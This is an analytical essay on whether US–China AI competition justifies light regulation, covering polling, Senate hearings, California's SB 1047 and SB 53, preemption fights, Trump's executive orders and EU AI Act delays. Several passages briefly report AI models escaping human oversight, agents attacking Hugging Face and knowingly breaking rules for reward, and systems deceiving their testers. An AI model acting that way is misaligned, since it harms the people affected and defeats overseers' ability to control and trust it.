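Most American voters do not prefer light regulation of AI, even though politicians and companies have spent years warning that AI rules would help China. This suggests that the argument does not work mainly by persuading voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. That question did not mention any downside to the standards, but even in polls that mention China, the share of respondents favouring speed over safety has rarely exceeded about a fifth.

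The argument may still have influenced the public. Support for rules might be higher if nobody had ever mentioned China, and the Politico poll suggests that the argument is more persuasive to Trump's supporters. They may be responding to the speaker as much as to the reasoning, since people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Polls also don't measure how much people care about the option they choose. A legislator can safely ignore 80% of voters if few of them will remember the issue at the next election, but a company that opposes the rule will remember it.

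It is therefore more likely that growth and security arguments succeed by influencing officials directly, because officials depend on investment, rely on companies for information or fear blame. The experiments make the main alternative, that voters demand light regulation, harder to believe. They do not confirm direct influence, because none of them included an official deciding on a real AI rule after hearing about China.

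The experiments also measure opinions within minutes of a single message. A real campaign lasts for months and reaches people through politicians, employers and friends. Its effect could be larger because people hear its arguments repeatedly, or smaller because they hear the counterarguments just as often and forget both.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how opinion changes in a crisis. No survey experiment can reproduce the alarm that followed Sputnik. A milder shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became the most downloaded app in the American app stores. Two months later, a majority in the Change Research survey still preferred stricter rules, even if they somewhat hurt American companies. A Chinese military breakthrough or a war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock and could shift opinion much further against regulation. A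 serious AI accident could shift it just as far toward regulation.

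## How has competition with China been used against AI rules?

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. In his notes, which a news photographer captured, the planned reply to any talk of breaking up Facebook was that it "strengthens Chinese companies". Transformer reports that he told the senators about "a real strategic and competitive threat" from China. If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

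Zuckerberg still accepted that companies should get special consent before using people's faces. Congress had not passed a general privacy law before 2018, and it did not pass one in the years that followed. The parties disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue, which is enough to explain the result without the warning about China. Illinois already required consent for face scans, and Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

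### Where the race story came from

*When the chips are down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the history of this argument, and Liu's article for Transformer draws on it. The history starts in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon began citing the threat from China. Facebook used it to argue against regulation. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, used it to argue for a larger Pentagon budget, and both won large defence contracts. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most mental work. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

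*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In that story, China is racing the United States to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance. There is no dispute that China competes in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage adding that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The AI Now Institute observed in 2019 that the loudest voices came from the technology industry and the American defence establishment.

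This research is good evidence of who made the argument, but weaker evidence of why they made it. A search of American debates will mostly find American speakers, so the claim depends on the comparison with Chinese plans and speeches. Transformer's article also accepts that some of the speakers were sincere. One of the paper's authors, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for think tanks that the article credits with shaping American policy on China. The article discloses this.

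Many politicians have believed both the safety story and the race story, although the Internet Governance Project (2026) describes the two as in direct conflict because one calls for slowing down and the other for speeding up. President Biden's advisers told reporters privately that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. The same administration still issued an order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Biden's farewell address called for both safeguards and American leadership over China.

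### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

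Little of the testimony Leach quotes uses China as a reason to avoid rules. William Dally of Nvidia wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, which is a reason to compete but not necessarily a reason to leave American companies unregulated. Under the same heading, Leach includes Altman's plea to protect small companies and researchers, which is unrelated to foreign competition.

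Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, warned the senators against copying China's "state-driven" approach to regulation. He portrayed China as a country with too many rules, which is hard to reconcile with the usual warning that Chinese developers race ahead because nobody restrains them.

Leach gives examples of each theme but doesn't count how often each came up, so the study can show that people made the argument but not how much it dominated. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but it labels only eight of the 21 simply as "Tech Industry" and three more as partly so. After hearing the industry's case, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, still proposed in September 2023 that an independent body should license advanced AI models. Licensing is one of the strictest forms of regulation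 available, so their proposal is also some evidence that the argument did not dominate, though Congress did not pass it.

### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

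According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the state's AI bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state and that the federal government should write the rules because AI is important to national security. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

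Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and did not mention China in his veto message. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something dangerous, and so would miss small but harmful models. He also made a mild growth argument, warning about curtailing innovation and noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom may have had other reasons, since members of Congress from his own party and large technology investors had urged him to veto the bill, but there is no public evidence that concern about a Chinese lead was among them.

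Exactly a year later, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies, since the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill dropped the earlier bill's mandatory shutdown capability, audits and special liability for disasters.

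SB 53 still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, however, which is close to the feature Newsom had criticised. The two bills differed mainly in what they demanded of companies, which suggests that the burden on industry mattered more to the outcome than his stated objection did. California adopted a safety law for frontier AI, the most capable models, even though the warning about China persisted.

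### The attempt to stop state laws

In July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks used competition with China to justify a decision that Trump had already made.

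Competition with China next became an argument against state AI laws. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, agreed that "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

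Later that month the House passed a tax and spending bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it after critics said it would still weaken protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

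That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators had no reason to defend a measure that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted for removal. The defeat is still informative because it happened in a Congress where leaders of both parties accepted the premise about China. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and parents' groups objected to losing laws that protected children. These opponents, many of them the president's allies, were defending existing laws and powers, so they did not have to show that China was slow.

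Supporters of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state laws, tried again that autumn. Trump wrote in November that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, as Congress had done to pass foreign investment controls in 2018, but gave up in early December.

Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It states that "to win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. New York's governor still signed a frontier AI law later that month. The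 law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

The order is the clearest case in which the government gave the race with China as its official reason for acting against AI rules. The argument had not persuaded Congress, which had twice declined to pass a ban on state AI laws before Trump issued the order. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), compared with ten years in an earlier proposal.

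### The order Trump postponed

By then the administration was also working on its own safety measure, an order under which AI companies could voluntarily let the government examine powerful models before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

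Trump was the person who made the decision, and he gave this reason on the same day. No other case in the American record has evidence as direct. But people close to the decision gave reporters other reasons:

- Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".
- Several technology executives could not attend, according to some of the people who spoke to reporters for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).
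- Sacks telephoned Trump that morning, and an official quoted by Lawfare said that he had "derailed" the order.

Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, but the night before the ceremony he began warning that a voluntary review could become compulsory, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls to Trump. Musk denied killing the order.

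Sacks reportedly objected to where the policy might lead, an objection that would make sense even if China had no AI industry. He also believes that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race, so his two reasons are hard to separate, as they are in Trump's case. A president who dislikes regulation will readily accept an argument that it helps China, and may find the argument convincing because of that dislike.

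Twelve days later he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Axios had reported that the earlier plan set a period of up to 90 days before release. The signed order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

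The shorter review fits a concern about losing time to China. Ninety days would be a third to a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks claimed in June. The licensing clause addresses Sacks's own worry almost exactly, and if officials added it after his call, it is good evidence that he influenced the text. Industry sources' questions about the Treasury's role had less effect, since the Treasury still leads the effort to coordinate repairs of software flaws.

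The argument therefore delayed the order by less than two weeks and probably weakened it, but the government still took on a new role. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats even the signed version as a sharp change for an administration that had begun by abolishing Biden's reporting rules. Officials later drafted another order to create a self-regulatory body for the companies that make the most advanced models, but that order had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

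### When the companies asked to slow down

AI companies had spent years warning that rules would let China win, but in September 2026 three of their leaders, Amodei, Altman and Musk, called for restraints. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", but he also said that guardrails were possible and, according to the Associated Press, that winning would itself help to deal with the risks.

Sacks instead told the company leaders that they set the pace of development and could "agree not to build" superintelligence. He may have been calling their bluff. If he meant it, though, his answer undercuts his warning three months earlier that overregulation could lose the lead to China, because a voluntary slowdown by every American developer would lose as much time as a compulsory one. This suggests that he objected mainly to government power.

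Amodei and Altman had both helped spread the idea of an AI race with China. Amodei had warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and proposed that a group of democracies grow quickly while denying rivals advanced chips. He used the argument mainly to support restrictions on China, which are compatible with safety rules at home and may even make them easier to adopt. OpenAI used it more broadly, mentioning China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the government's AI plan, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz also launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes, among other things, policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

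This made the leaders' request easy to refuse, because politicians could repeat what the industry had been saying since 2018. It doesn't make the leaders' later warnings false, since people can change their minds as a technology improves.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Amodei asked for more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. According to the Axios report *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called that plan "regulatory capture", an accusation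 about the company's motives that does not depend on China.

Congress was also slow for ordinary reasons. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Republican leaders let members go home for the rest of that month. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were again pressing for a Senate vote on an AI bill of theirs.

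In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked for binding federal standards, independent evaluations and no weakening of state laws. The campaigners were now arguing for regulation on security grounds. They cited a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and said that "our national security" was at stake.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

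| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm that models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

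None of the three bills is law, and Maloy is the only Republican among these sponsors. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Yet none of the bills would override stronger state laws, a large change from the ten-year ban the House passed in May 2025.

The administration moved too when a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, Trump's government has come close to the compulsory approval that Sacks feared in May.

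Trump gave the same reason for caution in May and in September, so that argument alone cannot explain why his policy became stricter between the spring and December. The summer's incidents, the companies' change of position and the November elections are more likely causes. In September, Garekar thought significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. That is still true of legislation, but the executive branch did not wait for Congress.

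### Europe's growth argument

The European Union adopted the world's first broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. European politicians who want to relax it mention China and the United States, but mostly as economic competitors. They mainly cite the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission in September 2024. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and counted about 100 laws and more than 270 regulators covering digital business. He blamed Europe's weak competitiveness on several causes, including regulation, expensive energy, divided capital markets and low investment, and called for at least €750 billion of extra investment a year.

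In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Draghi called for a pause limited to the rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying these rules as part of a package called the *digital omnibus*, which it said would save companies billions of euros in administrative costs.

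The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to comply by following detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies were badly behind schedule in writing them. Some governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Until the standards were ready, a firm could reasonably say that it did not know what compliance meant. The Commission at first tied the new start dates to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline in case they were never finished.

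In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. The duties for high-risk uses move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

It is hard to tell how much the growth argument contributed to the delay. The late standards might have forced some delay even without Draghi's report. But the Commission could have postponed the rules by a few months at a time, or asked companies to meet the parts of the law that needed no standards. It also put the delay in a package whose stated purpose was competitiveness, which suggests that the argument affected at least the length of the delay. People who apply for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the law's protections.

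The EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Employers and banks that use AI therefore got more time to comply, while the companies that build the most powerful models got no general extension.

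## Does competition with China justify leaving AI unregulated?

Supporters of light regulation can make a serious case from David Sacks's estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only six to nine months. A safety rule that delays carmakers by a few months does not change the balance of power between countries, but on his estimate a similar delay for American AI companies could use up much of the country's lead.

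A lead in AI also has military value, because armed forces already use AI to find targets, plan operations and break into computers. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere".

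Some people expect a lead in AI to bring far more than a better army. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each improvement will speed up the next. The first to build such systems would then pull further ahead every month and could eventually disarm everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, a country that falls even a few months behind might never catch up.

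Rules written early may also outlast the reasons for them. The American ban on supersonic flight over land stood for more than fifty years before a president ordered its repeal. A licensing office that Congress designs for today's models could spend decades examining the wrong things. But governments can sometimes adjust rules in time, as the European Union did when it postponed its rules on high-risk AI before they took effect. Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, which addresses most of this worry and has few drawbacks.

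### How much time would rules cost?

"Regulation" covers duties that take very different amounts of time:

| Duty | Example | What it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans | Nothing, though it takes staff time |
| Liability | Europe's strict product liability rules, from 9 December 2026 | Nothing directly, though companies may test for longer |
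| Testing | The White House's voluntary review of up to 30 days | Wider release |
| Licensing | Government approval under the proposed MONITOR Act | Release, for as long as the decision takes |
| Enforced waiting | Dario Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Research |

Delays to research add up, so they matter more than delays to release. Suppose a developer builds four models in a row and submits each one for a 30-day review. If it works on the next model during each review, every model reaches customers 30 days late, including the fourth. If the developer must instead wait 60 days before using each finished model to help build the next, the fourth model comes after three waits and arrives 180 days late, or 270 days late if each wait lasts 90 days. That delay of about six to nine months is as long as the entire lead Sacks described.

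The example exaggerates, because human researchers would keep working during a wait and Amodei's proposal covers only much stronger models. It still shows why lost time is a serious objection to repeated pauses but a weak one to disclosure. For licensing, the strength of the objection depends mostly on whether the regulator has a deadline.

Sacks himself wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to restrain AI companies, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In the interview covered in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability doesn't delay releases, and the threat of damages makes companies careful about harms for which a court can set damages. It works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns.

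In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation. Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. The British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms try out new products under supervision, cut firms' authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

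Both figures compare a slow regulator with a faster one, so they can't show that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Drug reviews also sped up partly because companies began paying fees that funded more reviewers. In the example closest to AI, IBM reported that data standards cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%, but IBM sells software for governing AI. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a regulator's staff and deadlines can matter as much as the standard it enforces.

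### Would China gain the time that America lost?

A delay in the United States helps China only if Chinese developers can use it, which depends partly on how close they are to American developers. Estimates of the gap vary with what the tester measures. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest American models at building the parts of a website that users see (front-end coding).

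Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, which is more relevant to a national security argument than web design. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested it that month, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent leading models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying.

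Percentages are a poor guide to the gap between US and Chinese AI. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, "the lowest on record". But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a gap of only 1.7% in February 2025, down from 9.3% in January 2024, so the two articles must be using different measures. The 1.7% comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

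Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where only the difference in points has a meaning. For a model rated 1,400, a 1.7% gap is about 24 points. The chance that users prefer its answer is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53,

or 53%. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would shrink although no model had changed. And a preference for one chatbot's answers says little about which country's models are better at hacking or research.

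Abiri concludes from such figures that leads in AI vanish within months, so there is little to protect. This confuses how long rivals take to match one model with how long a country can stay ahead. DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, about four months after its release, but OpenAI had already announced a successor. A country can stay eight months ahead for years if it keeps improving its models, and Sacks wants to protect that kind of lead. The lead seems to be shrinking slowly, though. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British government estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

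Arbel and Tokson argue more persuasively that followers advance partly by copying the leader. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but every competitor could see from the release that the approach worked. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

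Suppose copying the leader accounts for a share k of a follower's progress. A rule that delays the leader by d days then shortens its lead by only about (1 − k)d days, because the follower has less to copy in the meantime. If k is 40%, a 30-day delay shortens the lead by 18 days. Nobody has measured k, and it would fall during a long pause as followers ran out of things to copy. China also has many developers who could take over the lead from one another. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three leading American ones.

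If copying is important, the government can also protect the US lead by making copying harder. Rules that require AI companies to guard against theft and fraudulent accounts would slow China more than they slow the United States, which makes q negative.

### What is China trying to win?

The Chinese government made clear in its 2017 plan that it wants to lead in AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told senior officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips and basic software.

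China's more recent plans mostly concern using AI. The AI+ plan, which its cabinet published in August 2025, sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government, and sets no target for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China has not imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Moonshot, for instance, planned to let anyone download Kimi K3 within two weeks of its release, which would be unusual if the aim were a monopoly.

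Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are also evidence against an all-out race, because they put self-reliance ahead of speed. But a government preparing for a longer contest could make the same choice.

Some Chinese companies do have the larger goal. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company's primary objective. Officials could adopt that goal without announcing it, since the leadership's internal discussions are secret. A Chinese sprint to superintelligence therefore looks unlikely at present, but the public record is not enough to rule it out.

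American companies also attracted far more private AI investment than Chinese ones in 2024, $109 billion compared with $9.3 billion, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. But the Chinese figure leaves out state funds and what large companies spend from their own revenue. In February 2025, Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for computing and AI.

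China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". The government softened the rules before adopting them, dropping a general licence requirement and a clause requiring truthful output. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

Abiri uses these rules to reject the idea that China is a "wild west". He reports that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited about six months for approval in 2023, but also that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. Both can be true, because Baidu presented its chatbot in March and the rules took effect in August. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the rules taking effect, so most of Baidu's delay came from waiting for the government to decide on the rules.

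These rules do not make the two countries' burdens equal. They apply to products for the public, so a Chinese company can train a powerful model, or sell one to other businesses, without meeting them. They also deal largely with political speech, which has little to do with whether a model might escape control or help someone build a weapon. China does regulate AI, but it is broadly true that it does not require the tests proposed in Congress.

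Some Chinese analysts have made the same argument about competition, warning that China's 2023 rules might slow domestic companies more than Western ones. In both countries, people who want lighter rules can cite competition with the other.

### Does deregulation itself weaken security?

Under the dominance doctrine, the loss from falling behind, L in the break-even calculation, is almost unlimited. That would be true only if AI could keep improving itself without running into other limits. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI needs chips and electricity. In 2024, China added generating capacity equal to about a third of the American grid's total. Arbel and Tokson exaggerate when they write that it added more than the whole grid has, but it did add several times as much as the United States that year. A Chinese laboratory that started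 late could therefore catch up if electricity became the main constraint.

The winner would also have to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, many of whose weapons are not connected to any network an AI could attack. A winner that could not do this would be ahead but not safe. A rival that expected to be disarmed might attack first, so coming close to winning would be dangerous too.

Finally, the winner of the race would have to control the AI it built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. It also quotes three writers on AI strategy who fear that a race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". If superintelligence is so close that losing the race would be a catastrophe, then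 an uncontrolled system would be a catastrophe too. Hegseth compares the two risks without estimating either.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the stronger claim that leaving AI unregulated weakens national security even if the United States stays ahead. Abiri argues that AI spreads so quickly that a country racing without safeguards soon gives its enemies the same dangerous abilities. Abiri expects harm from disinformation and hacking now, from biological weapons within a few years, and from loss of control over AGI later.

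The case for leaving AI unregulated to compete with China is weakest for rules against disinformation. Abiri wants images to carry labels that record where they came from, and wants social media platforms to disclose how they promote content. A foreign intelligence service will not label its forgeries, and it can make them with a model from another country. Duties on American platforms could still limit the spread of those forgeries, and they would not slow AI developers, so the race with China is hardly a reason to reject them.

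Abiri's own argument about how fast AI spreads weakens the case for purely domestic AI rules against biological weapons. An American rule can stop American models from helping someone make a pathogen, but if foreign developers match those models within months and let anyone download the result, the rule protects people only for those months. Governments would then get more lasting protection from regulating the companies that make DNA to order, since a would-be attacker needs physical material whichever model gives the advice.

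Some of the evidence on how quickly models leak is also unreliable. The article says that the files for Meta's Llama 3 model leaked within days, but Meta released that model openly. It was an earlier version that leaked, in 2023. The article also mentions an "Orca-2025 incident" that the sources in its footnote do not describe.

Loss of control is the risk that best supports Abiri's view. If an American company's system breaks into a hospital's computers or deceives the people testing it, the harm starts in the United States whatever China does. A domestic testing rule can prevent such harm even if no other country adopts it. It can also keep an army from relying on a targeting system that would fail in battle. So competition with China is a much weaker objection to rules about how American systems behave than to rules that try to keep knowledge from spreading.

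### Three ways to escape the choice

One reply to the race argument is that safety rules make a country stronger. Autumn Dorsey of the conservative Heritage Foundation argues in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025) that the country whose people use AI will win, and that Americans don't trust it enough. In China, 83% of people think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI. In one survey, 81% of people said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use.

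Survey answers do not show that people would buy more AI if Congress passed a law. Businesses may hold back because of cost, or because the product does not yet help them. Dorsey also says that China can simply order its people to use AI, which would make the Chinese figure poor evidence that trust drives adoption. The trust argument supports rules that customers notice, such as protection for children who use chatbots, much better than it supports rules against catastrophic risks inside a laboratory. Wide use at home also would not necessarily give the United States better military AI.

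A second reply is that the lead matters, but the United States should use some of it to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to build a large enough lead that it could "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Under his plan, once China saw that it could not win, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting common safety rules. Amodei's waiting periods would use up a little of the lead at each step.

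Supporters of this plan rarely mention that the national lead belongs to several competing companies, which Arbel and Tokson note change places on the leaderboards almost every month. A company that stopped for three months to work on safety would lose its position to another American company long before China caught up. The companies could use the lead for safety only if a rule bound all of them, so anyone who defends the lead as time for caution needs regulation.

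The government must also be willing to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to give up time for it, and warns that China might attack before the United States finished. An official who believes that every lost month helps China can always find a reason to postpone slowing down. A law could reduce this problem by stating in advance which test results would trigger a pause.

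The third reply is to bind China too, as the Montreal Protocol bound foreign producers of CFCs. An agreement would answer the race argument most completely, but each side would need to know that the other was keeping it. Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. It is much harder to tell whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access that companies and armies will resist giving. Software, unlike missiles, can also be copied and hidden on a disk.

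Progress would also weaken any limit over time. According to figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the cost of training a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell by about 70% a year between 2020 and 2022. If a treaty banned training runs that cost more than $1 billion, at that rate a model that cost $1 billion to train when the ban began would cost $300 million after one year, $27 million after three and $2.4 million after five. Costs may not fall as fast for the newest models, but negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and smaller projects would be harder to detect. A treaty might therefore work for several years but not permanently.

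Some forms of cooperation need less verification. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, so the agreement depends on each side's interest in keeping it, but neither side has much to gain from letting AI start a nuclear war.

Governments can also share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so the United States could publish a method for preventing that even without a treaty. But some methods for making AI obey instructions also make it more useful, including to an army.

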